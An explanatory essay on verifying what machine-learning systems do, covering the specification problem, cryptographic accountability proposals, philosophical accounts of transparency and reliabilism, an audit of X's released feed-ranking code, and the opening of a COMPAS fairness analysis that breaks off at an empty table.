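# Verifying what a machine-learning model does: the criterion problem for algorithmic transparency

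## What it means to verify a program, and what changes when the program is learned

Algorithmic transparency is the effort to show the workings of computer systems to the people who oversee them or are affected by their decisions. Software helps to grant loans, choose tax returns for audit and rank the posts in a feed. Legal scholars had been asking to see inside such systems for twenty years when *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the demand. The assumption behind this demand is that a person who sees the workings can tell whether the system does what it should. This is roughly true of an ordinary program. But many of these systems are *learned models*, programs whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set in training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A person can see all the workings of a learned model and still not know what it does.

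### Checking a program against its specification

To verify a program is to compare it with a *specification*, a statement of what the program should do that is precise enough that any given behaviour either meets it or doesn't. Suppose a lender decides to approve an application if and only if the applicant's income is larger than their debt. This rule is the specification. A programmer writes one line of code that subtracts debt from income and approves the application if the result is above 0. A reviewer can compare the code with the specification and see that they agree for every possible applicant, because the line contains the whole rule.

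Specifications for real software are longer. Kroll and colleagues describe one as a set of *invariants*, facts about a program's behaviour that hold whatever data it receives, for example that only certain users can open a given record, or that the program never crashes. The strongest check is a mathematical proof that the invariant holds in all cases, and researchers have completed such proofs for entire operating systems. Reading the code gives less assurance. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming error that exposed much of the internet to attack, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Testing also gives less assurance than proof, because it covers only the inputs that somebody tries. H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that, for any nontrivial property of a program's behaviour, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. Engineers avoid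 this problem by writing programs in a form that makes the proof possible, which is why Kroll and colleagues want designers to plan for verification from the start.

Verification does not check whether the specification is the right one, which is the purpose of *validation*. The lender's rule approves a person who earns 4 and owes 3, even though that person may have nothing left for repayments after paying rent. Comparing the code with the rule will not reveal this problem, because the code implements the rule correctly.

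The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows that a program can pass one of the two checks and fail the other. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) recounts that the rocket's engineers had reused a guidance module that had worked on Ariane 4. The module stored horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767, and Ariane 5's flight produced a larger one. The rocket went off course, began to break up about 37 seconds after launch, and destroyed itself. The module was correct for the old rocket's velocities, but nobody had adequately checked whether the old rocket's requirements suited the new one.

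### A rule that the code does not contain

If the lender instead has a program learn the rule from records of past loans, the line of code becomes "approve if w1\*income + w2\*debt + b is above 0". Here w1, w2 and b are *parameters*, the numbers inside a learned model that are set during training. For an applicant with income 4 and debt 3, the parameters (1, −1, 0) give 4 − 3 + 0 = 1, and the program approves. With the same code, the parameters (1, −2, 0) give 4 − 6 + 0 = −2, and the program refuses.

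A training program starts from arbitrary parameters, computes the output for an example in the records, measures how far that output is from the recorded answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many examples until the errors stop falling. Records in which borrowers with income 4 and debt 3 mostly repaid would move the parameters towards something like (1, −1, 0), and records in which they mostly defaulted would move them towards (1, −2, 0). Kroll and colleagues point out that the source code of such a system exposes the learning method but not the decision rule. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel similarly distinguishes at least two algorithms in any machine-learning system, the one that guides the learning and the one that the learning produces.

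For the lender, publishing three numbers would be enough to make the rule readable. Anyone who has the line of code and (1, −2, 0) can see that a unit of debt counts twice as much as a unit of income. This doesn't work for a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, because it has billions of parameters. Such a model is trained to predict the next *token* of a text, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its training data contains trillions of tokens from billions of *documents*, which are individual texts such as web pages. OLMo 2, a model whose makers published its training data, was trained on 3.2 billion documents. The code and parameters still determine everything the model does, but nobody can read the rule off them. Between input and output, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers. A *representation* is the pattern by which these numbers encode something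 about the input, such as that a sentence is in French. Programmers don't assign representations their meaning, so researchers have to discover it afterwards.

A person who wants to know what a learned model does can therefore inspect four things: code, parameters, training data and behaviour.

- The code fixes the form of the rule. In the lender's case it shows that only income and debt enter the decision, which is worth knowing.
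- The parameters fix which rule of that form the program applies. To watch a model's representations is to watch its parameters at work on a particular input.
- The training data show where the rule came from, and what kinds of applicant the records never contained.
- Behaviour gives the rule's results one input at a time. An applicant with income 4 and debt 1 scores 3 under the first set of parameters and 2 under the second, so a tester who tried only this applicant would see two approvals and find no difference.

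### Proof without disclosure

The little that disclosed code reveals is one reason to seek an alternative to disclosure, and Kroll and colleagues had others. Tax evaders could use a published audit rule to avoid audits, the data behind a decision are often private, and a person who has read the published rule may still wonder whether anyone applied it in their case. Kroll and colleagues set out to guarantee *procedural regularity*, which means that an authority consistently applies an announced set of rules to every case. It has four parts. The authority uses the same policy for each decision. It fixes and records that policy before it knows whom the policy will affect. Anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce the decision. If the decision needs a random input, no interested party controls that input.

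Two cryptographic tools make these guarantees checkable. A *commitment* is a short string computed from a file. The authority can publish it without revealing the file's contents, and no one can later produce a different file that matches it. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces an observer that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The authority publishes separate commitments to its policy, the inputs in a case and the outcome, and then proves that the committed policy, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome. If the person affected goes to court, the court can order the authority to reveal what it committed to.

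Their worked example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, which allots a limited number of US visas at random. Some applicants suspect that officials favour certain people, and in the 2012 lottery programming errors produced wrong results. Publishing the software would not let anyone check a result, because the software drew its random numbers from the computer's operating system and would pick different winners each time it ran. Under the proposed design, the State Department would publish commitments to its code and to the applications, and would derive every random choice from one recorded starting number, drawn partly at a public ceremony. It would then prove that the code, run on those applications with that starting number, produces the announced winners. The proposal admits that it is harder to prove that nobody added invented applicants to the pool.

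An auditor can compare the lottery's code with the rule written in the statute, but a learned rule has no such text. The lender could commit to the line of code together with the parameters (1, −2, 0) and prove to a refused applicant that these hidden numbers, the same for everybody, produce a refusal. This would rule out favouritism and after-the-fact tampering, but the proof would work equally well for (1, −1, 0), or for parameters learned from decades of prejudiced lending. Kroll and colleagues recognise this problem and write that, because no designer fixed the rule, policymakers must first name the properties they want the system to have, which the tools can then certify. One of their examples is a proof that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different.

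One such property for the lender's model is that a higher income should never turn an approval into a refusal. This line of code has that property exactly when w1 is not negative, so both sets of parameters satisfy it, but they give different decisions for the applicant with income 4 and debt 3. A few invariants make up only a partial specification, which many different rules can meet. Proofs of this sort also quickly become hard as the number of parameters grows, even for a very small neural network (a learned model built from many simple connected units). Some systems keep learning after every decision, so any disclosed or committed version is out of date almost at once.

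### Whether opacity is a choice

Two years after leading that proposal, Kroll (2018) went further in *The fallacy of inscrutability* and denied that any system is completely inscrutable. Kroll argues that people who call a program a black box are looking at the wrong object. Somebody chose the program for a purpose and judged it fit for that purpose, and an overseer can demand the reasons for that judgement. A system can be understood *intensionally*, through its design (what the builders wanted, which alternatives they rejected and why), or *extensionally*, by measuring its inputs, outputs and consequences. Where outsiders can do neither, Kroll attributes this to the power of those who control the system. Kroll calls it "malpractice" when the controllers themselves cannot account for the system because they applied a learning method to data without asking what the result should capture.

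Kroll also distrusts explanations of single decisions. A credit model may rely on clothing because well-dressed borrowers repay more often. An accurate explanation would report this reliance, but that would not make clothing a sound basis for credit. The explanation for a wrong output can also be just as plausible as the explanation for a right one. Kroll therefore wants validation, which is evidence that the model tracks creditworthiness and not merely its correlates.

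This is persuasive about responsibility but less so about knowledge, as a comparison with Creel's account shows. Creel sets aside secrecy and lay ignorance to examine the opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access, and divides transparency into three forms.

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the system as a whole carries out. Climate models can lose it when programmers add local patches that make the model run but have no basis in theory.
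- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code brings that algorithm about. Cosmologists had less of it than they thought: when a team compared two standard software packages on the same calculation, the comparison uncovered coding errors of which the field had been unaware.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and input data. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a balloon-borne telescope, and no study of the code will show that they did.

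A person can have any one of these without the others. Someone who reads the lender's line of code but doesn't have the parameters knows how the program computes its answer, but not which lending rule it follows. Someone with a log of the run might see that a clerk had typed an income of 4 as 40.

The gap is wider in a neural network. Creel observes that a person with the input and the parameters could in principle trace the response of every unit up to the final classification, but the trace would still leave unclear why the network succeeded and how much each unit contributed. So functional transparency is missing even where nothing is hidden. The builders may still have had grounds for deploying the network, as Kroll could reply, but those grounds will mostly be measurements of its behaviour on the cases they tried, not knowledge of the rule that will govern the next case. Kroll's argument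 also depends on the system having a purpose narrow enough to test against. A credit model has such a purpose, but a language model that people use for law, cookery and programming has one only in a loose sense, and its builders cannot have judged its fitness for each use.

### The problem of the criterion

Suppose a method gives a description in words of the rule a network follows, something the trace does not provide. We would still need to check that description. If the method describes the lender's program as counting debt double, anyone can confirm this from the program's parameters, (1, −2, 0). The parameters provide the *ground truth*, an answer known independently of the method being tested. For a large model, no one has a readable answer to look up, so testing a method requires known answers that we could get only from a method we already trust.

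Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* separates two doubts that arise here. The external doubt is whether the patterns in the model match the world. The internal doubt is whether the *counterfactuals* that researchers extract from the model, claims about what the output would have been had something been different, are true of the model itself. For example, "Had this applicant's debt been 1, the lender would have approved" is a correct counterfactual under (1, −2, 0). An explanation has *faithfulness* if it describes the process that produced the output, but an explanation without it can still sound sensible.

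Ground truth is also not always readily available. Sullivan's example is a study of racial bias in American police stops, where the records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers thought this was a source of error and suggested using the driver's own report or a third person's judgement of the licence photograph. Each choice could give a different measured bias, and deciding which of them is the truth about race is partly a social and political matter. Sullivan adds that we should demand more evidence when a mistaken acceptance would do more harm.

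Philosophers have known a general form of this circle since antiquity. The earliest surviving statement is by Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic, and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave it its modern form as "the problem of the criterion". Chisholm asked what we know and how we can tell whether we know it. Answering either question seems to require answering the other first. Chisholm called someone who starts with a criterion for knowledge and accepts whatever passes it a *methodist*, and someone who starts with clear instances of knowledge, such as that one has a hand, and works out the criterion from them a *particularist*. The sceptic holds that neither is justified in starting there. Chisholm sided with the particularists and admitted that this begged the question against the sceptic. Researchers studying learned models can start in either way. They can build a model with a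 known peculiarity and see whether a method finds it, as a particularist would, or accept only what they can prove, as a methodist would.

### Trust without insight

A third reply gives up the demand to see inside. Reliabilism, developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. People trusted their eyesight long before anyone understood optics. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations, using an espresso machine as an illustration. After one good cup, a good cup tomorrow is more likely if the machine is reliable than if an unreliable machine made the first one by luck. The view, *computational reliabilism*, now extends to machine learning. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI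 Interactions* (2026), the user gains defeasible reasons (ones that later evidence can overturn) to base action and further thought on outputs.

In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán defined reliability by how often a system gets things right. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines it instead as the system's propensity to get things right, so past successes, such as a good score, are only part of the evidence for it. The rest comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which are of three types: the system's technical performance, including how its makers validated it; its connection with established science and expert knowledge; and its reception by communities that test, replicate and dispute its results.

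A notorious face classifier shows why Durán wants more than a score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the authorities. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it ranked the pair correctly about 95 times in 100. (Durán misreads the figure as 95% of classifications correct.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of pictures.

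Durán holds that its outputs are still unjustified, because criminality is a social and legal category and nothing in accepted science ties it to the distance between a person's eyes. On this view, inspecting the network would not help either, because it is circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it. But inspection might have shown that the network relied on something irrelevant in the photographs, which would have been a good reason to reject it. Durán acknowledges in a note that a defender of explanation methods could reply this way.

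The main objection to reliabilism about algorithms comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In his example, a face-matching program with an excellent record places an innocent person at a crime scene. The error barely changes the program's average accuracy, but Humphreys thinks it is enough to withdraw the judgement that the program is reliable. Durán takes the challenge seriously and replies that such an error occurs when one of the indicators was inadequate, incorrect or missing, as the check on the reused module was for Ariane 5. On his view, one should then suspend or revise one's trust on stated conditions. This is sensible advice, but it identifies the faulty indicator only after the error has happened. A good record in one place also may not hold elsewhere. Durán notes that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which advised on cancer treatment in the United States with some success, matched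 local doctors' best judgement in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, lists among the view's difficulties that an artefact's internal features may be indispensable to its reliability, in which case outside indicators alone cannot establish that it is reliable.

As a reply to the problem of the criterion, reliabilism works best where later events show whether an output was correct. The record it relies on is a list of outputs that somebody has compared with something else. A lender, for example, can count how many borrowers repay and how many default. Even this count is one-sided, because applicants whom the program refuses never get the chance to repay, so the lender can't count the mistaken refusals. No later event shows whether an explanation of a model's inner workings was right, so the record of a method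 that produces such explanations has to come from test cases that somebody built or already understood.

What an attempt at verification establishes therefore depends on what people inspected, what they compared it with, who judged the result, and what finding would have counted as failure. They might inspect code, parameters, training data or behaviour, and compare it with a written specification, a recorded outcome or another method's answer. Wu and Zhang inspected behaviour, compared it with labels taken from conviction records and wanted lists, and judged the result themselves. Accuracy near chance would have counted as failure, but no result in their design could have counted against the assumption that a conviction is the kind of thing a face can show.

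## X's published feed code: reading the code of a system whose decisions are learned

The social network X, formerly Twitter, shows users a "For You" feed that mixes posts from accounts they follow with posts from accounts they don't. People of opposite politics suspect the company of biasing it. According to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, many conservatives felt that Twitter restricted their reach when Jack Dorsey ran it, and critics of Elon Musk, the present owner, accuse him of increasing his own reach.

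On 31 March 2023 Musk released much of the feed's source code and offered a standard for judging the release. Musk wrote that any interested person would now be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The post appears in an appendix to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), an audit of a later version of the code by two researchers at the University of St. Gallen. One merit of this standard is that a release could fail it. A tester could take a volunteer's account, use the published material to work out which posts should appear, and compare that list with what the app displayed. Musk didn't say how many matches would count as reasonable accuracy. The larger difficulty is that meeting the standard requires predicting the feed's behaviour, and a learned system's code alone doesn't determine its behaviour.

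### How the feed scores a post

When a user opens the feed, X's software first gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 of them in the 2025 version. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the software finds the others through models of users' interests. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that carry a safety flag. For each candidate, a learned model predicts the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a fixed number, the ranking weight for that action, and adds up the results:

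score = sum over all actions of (ranking weight × predicted probability)

The ranked posts then go into the feed together with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

X published its ranking weights for 2026 in August of that year. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for a report. Suppose the model gives one user, Ana, a 0.1 chance of liking a post, 0.01 of replying, 0.001 of copying the link and 0.0001 of reporting it (these probabilities are invented). The post's score for Ana is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.0234 = 0.0966. If the corresponding probabilities for another user, Ben, are 0.04, 0.002, 0 and 0.0003, his score for the post is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0 − 0.0702 = −0.0402, which puts it below everything with a positive score. The post and the weights are the same for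 both users, so the difference in score comes entirely from the model's probabilities.

In August, many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X's engineers added a comment to the code explaining that the ranking weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of likes or reports. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a large ranking weight to affect the score. In Ana's case, the predicted report subtracts a little under half of what the predicted like adds.

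### What the 2023 release left out

In 2023 outsiders had the formula but could not obtain the probabilities. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained why in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Twitter had released code for training its models, but not the trained models or the records of user behaviour they had learned from, because publishing either would have violated users' privacy. A programmer who had searched the release for trained models told Robison (2023), a reporter at *Fortune*, that without them the release was "all hat and no cattle". Twitter suggested training on simulated data, which can teach an engineer how to build a recommender, but not why Twitter's recommender showed a certain post to a certain person. The company also withheld the training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts, because it worried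 that people would use the code to evade them.

The ranking weights were not in the code either. Twitter adjusts them often, so it stores them separately and had to publish them in another file. That file had changed once by the time Narayanan wrote, which may be why accounts of it differ. In an April 2023 post for CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, Messing reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives 13.5.

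Narayanan nevertheless considered this short table the most important part of the release. He welcomed its lack of a term for how long a user would linger on a post, because people linger on trashy content that they would never share. The 2026 table has such a term. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code that its author made with the help of AI, gives the term's ranking weight as 0.004 per predicted second. Anyone can find this policy change by comparing the two tables, without reading any code. Narayanan recommended that platforms disclose such settings whether or not they disclose their code. He also thought data much more revealing than code, because models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

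### Reading the 2025 code backwards

X updated the repository substantially in September 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer audited that version. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code directly, and it concerned news apps. X's repository has about 615,000 lines, mostly in Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. Reading all of it was not realistic, so Bekavac and Mayer devised what they call a *backwards walk*, which starts from the finished timeline and follows each decision back to whatever produced it.

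1. They listed the components that X's own help pages and staff described as live or new. These statements only determined where to look. Every claim about the code rests on the code itself.
2. They started at the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each listed component.
3. They checked *reachability*, which means that the feed X serves actually leads to the component. They set aside code that nothing calls.
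4. They traced every signal that a component uses to its source, until it either resolved inside the repository or left it.
5. They gave each component one of four inspectability classes and recorded every unresolved dependency of running code as a *dead-end*.

The classes describe how much an auditor can learn from the release. The "parameters" in the name of Class II are settings that engineers choose, not values that the model learns in training.

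| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The discount on posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III, interface only | A call to an outside service, and the kind of answer it returns | The ranking model |
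| IV, opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes by following a single post through the code. The post is a reply from an author whom the viewer does not follow and who has a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of a subscription. The software retrieves the reply from one of about 35 sources. Settings outside the code determine which sources run (Class II), and several sources query indexes that X did not release (Class III). The reply must be less than 48 hours old, not a duplicate, and new to the viewer (all Class I). The software then fetches more data from external services, including whether the author has a checkmark. A model named Navi, which also runs as an external service, predicts 15 probabilities (Class III), and the program combines them using ranking weights from outside the code (Class II).

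The program then discounts the score twice, multiplying it by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original. The code doesn't establish that X takes almost 44% off the score of such replies, because 0.75 is only a default that X can override while the system runs. A default may reveal little about the value X actually uses. All 30 ranking weights in the code, for example, default to 0.0, which would give every post a score of 0.

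The audit found 13 dead ends: three in Class II, six in Class III and four in Class IV. They include Navi and an alternative ranking model called Phoenix, the production values of the ranking weights, the switches that determine which components run, and the source of the evergreen table. An outsider therefore can't tell how much a paid checkmark counts, or which kinds of engagement X rewards.

Even when the release contains a formula in full, readers may not be able to tell how it affects the timeline. X computes a reputation for each account from a raw value based on who follows whom. It converts that value to 130 + 5.21 × ln(raw value), rounded and kept between 0 and 100. A raw value of 0.000001 gives 58, before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but in the 2025 version the reputation affects the timeline only as an input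 to the ranking model, so nobody outside X knows whether a reputation of 58 helps an account's posts rank higher.

Using the reachability check, Bekavac and Mayer found that 36 other apparent dead-ends were in 2023 code that X had left in place but that the new feed no longer reaches. These are references to settings that the 2025 repository does not define anywhere, though the July 2023 version defines all of them. The settings include filters against links to "competitor" sites and a switch that exempted verified authors from a requirement on other strangers' posts. An auditor who skipped the check could have accused X of practices it had dropped. The check follows the connections in the released code, which may differ from the ones X deploys, so Bekavac and Mayer present all their findings as statements about the release.

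### Labels without definitions

The 2025 update also added Grok, X's large language model. When X switches this part of the system on, Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post, including whether it is spam, whether it is "low quality", and a score for "slop". Four filters can then remove posts that Grok has marked as gore, adult content, spam or violent. The spam filter's code is short and readable. It drops a post if the spam annotation is true. But the release omits the prompts, the model and the definitions of the labels, so readers can't tell from it what makes a post spam. The software only reads Grok's finished answer from a store.

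A label's name is poor evidence of the criteria behind it. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, which received notice that certain web addresses were on a "safety blocklist". The list included the sites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press. A researcher who obtained access to X's older classifiers could at least have studied how a model of known design separated abusive posts from acceptable ones. Publishing Grok's prompts and parameters would help only partly, because Grok may label the same post differently on a second run. X's feed uses Grok's first label, so an auditor would also need the stored labels.

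### The rewrite of 2026

In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it, because their work had already begun and X's help pages still pointed to the old repository, so their 13 dead-ends do not describe the new code. According to PPC Land (2026), Musk had promised on 10 January to release, within seven days, all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and to publish it again every four weeks. The code appeared on 20 January.

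The new system relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. X (2026) states in the repository's description that its engineers adapted the transformer from Grok-1, an earlier public release of Grok. X also writes there, in a line that helloai quotes, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." A hand-engineered feature is an input that a programmer defined, such as whether an author has a checkmark, and the 2023 system had hundreds of them. Removing them makes the code shorter and easier to follow, but it also removes much of what readers could learn from the code, because they can find a multiplier that favours some accounts there but not a preference for those accounts that the model has learned.

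The January release also withheld more than its predecessor. X left out the ranking weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* notes that the trained parameters and training data were also missing, so readers could learn that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but not how strongly. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Engadget that such releases give a "pretense" of transparency, since nobody can use them to audit the system. On 15 May X added a version that runs from end to end with a small demonstration model, which lets programmers confirm that the parts fit together but does not produce the predictions that rank users' feeds.

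The release of 13 August 2026 made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that the official repository is now a little over 36% Rust, about 30% Python and 24% Scala. According to Antipov, X added the ranking weights, the filters that limit a post's visibility, the code for training and running Phoenix (now its main ranking model), and synthetic data and reduced configurations for experiments.

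The new code still contains many hand-set rules. The sentence about features concerns the model's inputs, but many of these rules apply after the model runs. When several posts by one author compete for places, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, and the share never falls below 25%. Posts from strangers keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. One post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around fifteenth place. If two people follow each other, the ranking weight for a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. An outsider can now recompute all these adjustments. In Bekavac and Mayer's terms, publishing the values moves such rules from Class II to Class I, provided that X runs the feed with those values.

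Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker outside the company. They can run the program, but not the ranker that X's users encounter. An anonymous guide to the repository, *What's missing* (2026), lists the absent pieces, including Phoenix's trained parameters, the live server that retrieves candidate posts, and several severity cutoffs that X replaced with the placeholder 9.99. The August release supplies none of the four probabilities needed to calculate Ana's score of 0.0966.

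### The case for incomplete disclosure

Thickstun's complaint is fair by Musk's criterion, because no release so far would let an outsider predict a user's feed. But the releases have let people learn or prove some things that they otherwise could not have.

The best example is the treatment of paying accounts. The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. Twitter's subscription page advertised priority for subscribers' replies but did not mention a boost for their ordinary posts. Messing thought that the written evidence in the code might matter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Narayanan warned against reading the multipliers as a two- to fourfold gain in audience, because a higher score leads to more engagement, which affects later scores. He added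 that only Twitter could measure the total effect. By 2025 the explicit boosts had been removed or were in code that no longer ran. The checkmark had become an input to the ranking model, where it might raise a score, lower it or have no effect.

Reading the code can also reveal features that no test of behaviour would find, because they don't change the feed. One of Grok's 13 annotations labels a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. A comment by X's programmers describes the label as "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer confirmed that no filter, multiplier or model input in the release uses it. If a switch that is off by default is turned on, the code counts how many posts of each kind a viewer received and logs the totals under that viewer's ID.

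A published formula can support research even when the model behind it stays private. Li and Gao studied the effects of adding up the model's weighted predictions to score a post. With the 2026 ranking weights, a 50% chance of a like adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the score, and a 5% chance of a reply adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so quick reactions can fully make up for missing replies. Li and Gao suspected that this helps unreliable sources. In their collection of tweets from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with a tweet that linked to a low-credibility site, against 46.4% for a high-credibility one with the same total engagement. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm, calibrated a simulation on these tweets and tested different scoring rules. Changing the ranking weights did little to close the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sources and sometimes widened it.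 The gap narrowed under a rule that reduces a post's score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. The reconstruction did not include X's trained model or internal logs, but the results are still evidence about the effects of an additive score.

Regulators can also learn from disclosure what to ask for. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, for instance to elections and fundamental rights. They must also explain the main factors in their recommendations in plain language. Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to non-public data that they need to assess those risks. That paragraph does not mention source code, though nothing in the article excludes it.

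Bekavac and Mayer turned their dead ends into specific requests, where a researcher who knows only that X has a ranking algorithm could make only a vague one. To learn what the checkmark does, they would ask X for the scores of matched posts with the checkmark turned on and off. For Grok, they would ask for the prompts, the definition of each label, its error rates and a sample of stored annotations. They would also ask for the production values of the ranking weights and switches, and for a list of the code actually in use.

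Several earlier studies measured skews in the feed. Twitter's own researchers, for example, found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Such studies can't show whether a skew comes from the users, the choice of candidate posts or the ranking weights. Bekavac and Mayer point out that platforms' legal protections in the United States and the EU cover what users post, not the platforms' own design decisions, so the source of a skew could affect who is legally responsible for it. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including the misleading design of the checkmark and X's handling of researchers' access to data, but the decision did not concern ranking.

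One drawback of publishing the rules is that spammers can read them too. Narayanan did not think this was a reason for secrecy in principle, since platforms can detect manipulation and adjust their systems to resist it. Bekavac and Mayer concede that full disclosure of safety thresholds would help coordinated groups evade them, but add that outsiders cannot tell which omissions X made for this reason.

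### What the full model would add

If X also released Phoenix's trained parameters, researchers could give the model pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as the author, and see how every predicted probability changes. They could replace the invented numbers for Ana and Ben with real ones. With a volunteer's history of likes and replies and a pool of candidate posts, they could attempt something close to the test that Musk's promise implies.

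X may be unable to release the model lawfully or safely, because it learned from private behaviour. But outsiders can test a model without possessing it. The requested matched scores, with the checkmark on and off, would show the checkmark's effect while the parameters stayed on X's computers.

Even a copy of the model would not be enough to reproduce the feed. The model scores only the posts that the retrieval systems pass to it, and the release would still omit the labels, filters and experimental settings around it. The copy would also soon be out of date. Musk said in March 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited received two substantive updates in the two and a half years after its first release. Someone would also have to confirm that X is running the published model. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside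 reviewers to check that the running system matches the public code, as reported in TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until they do, or until X publishes cryptographic commitments of the kind Kroll and colleagues designed for the visa lottery, readers have to trust that the two match.

In August 2026, X set a broader aim than Musk had in 2023. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, the company said it wanted people to be able to find out for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach, why they see particular content, and whether the system is fair. X has begun testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have restricted their posts' reach over the past month. The model and its inputs would explain much of why a post appeared. Fairness is harder to check because the statement does not define it. With the full model, researchers could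 measure how the feed treats any two groups of authors, but they would still need to know which differences count as unfair.

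## The COMPAS risk score: one set of predictions, two incompatible tests of fairness

COMPAS is a scoring program that American courts and corrections departments use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), kept the formula secret, but journalists obtained the scores of thousands of defendants and looked up what each of them did afterwards. Outsiders could therefore compare the predictions with outcomes without seeing the formula, whereas X let them read much of its feed's code but gave them no way to work out what a user would see. The journalists and the company drew opposite conclusions from the COMPAS records because they used different criteria of fairness. Researchers soon proved that a score can almost never meet both criteria.

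### What the score is for

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The program uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper that describes several such tools. The program uses some of the answers to compute a raw score for the risk of any new crime and another for the risk of a violent one. It converts each raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with those of a reference population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

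Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders, but courts adopted it for other decisions. Broward County, Florida, uses it mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. In Wisconsin, judges received the scores in presentence reports. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that the score describes groups rather than individuals. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

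### Two tests of the same scores

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes the analysis. ProPublica kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It checked 400 of the matches and found that 3.75% were wrong.

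They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, because Northpointe's guide says the score predicts a new offence within that time. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. "Reoffended" in these data therefore means that the police arrested the person again. The team treated every medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. They had two years of records for 7,214 people, and the Black and white defendants among them divide as follows.

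| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
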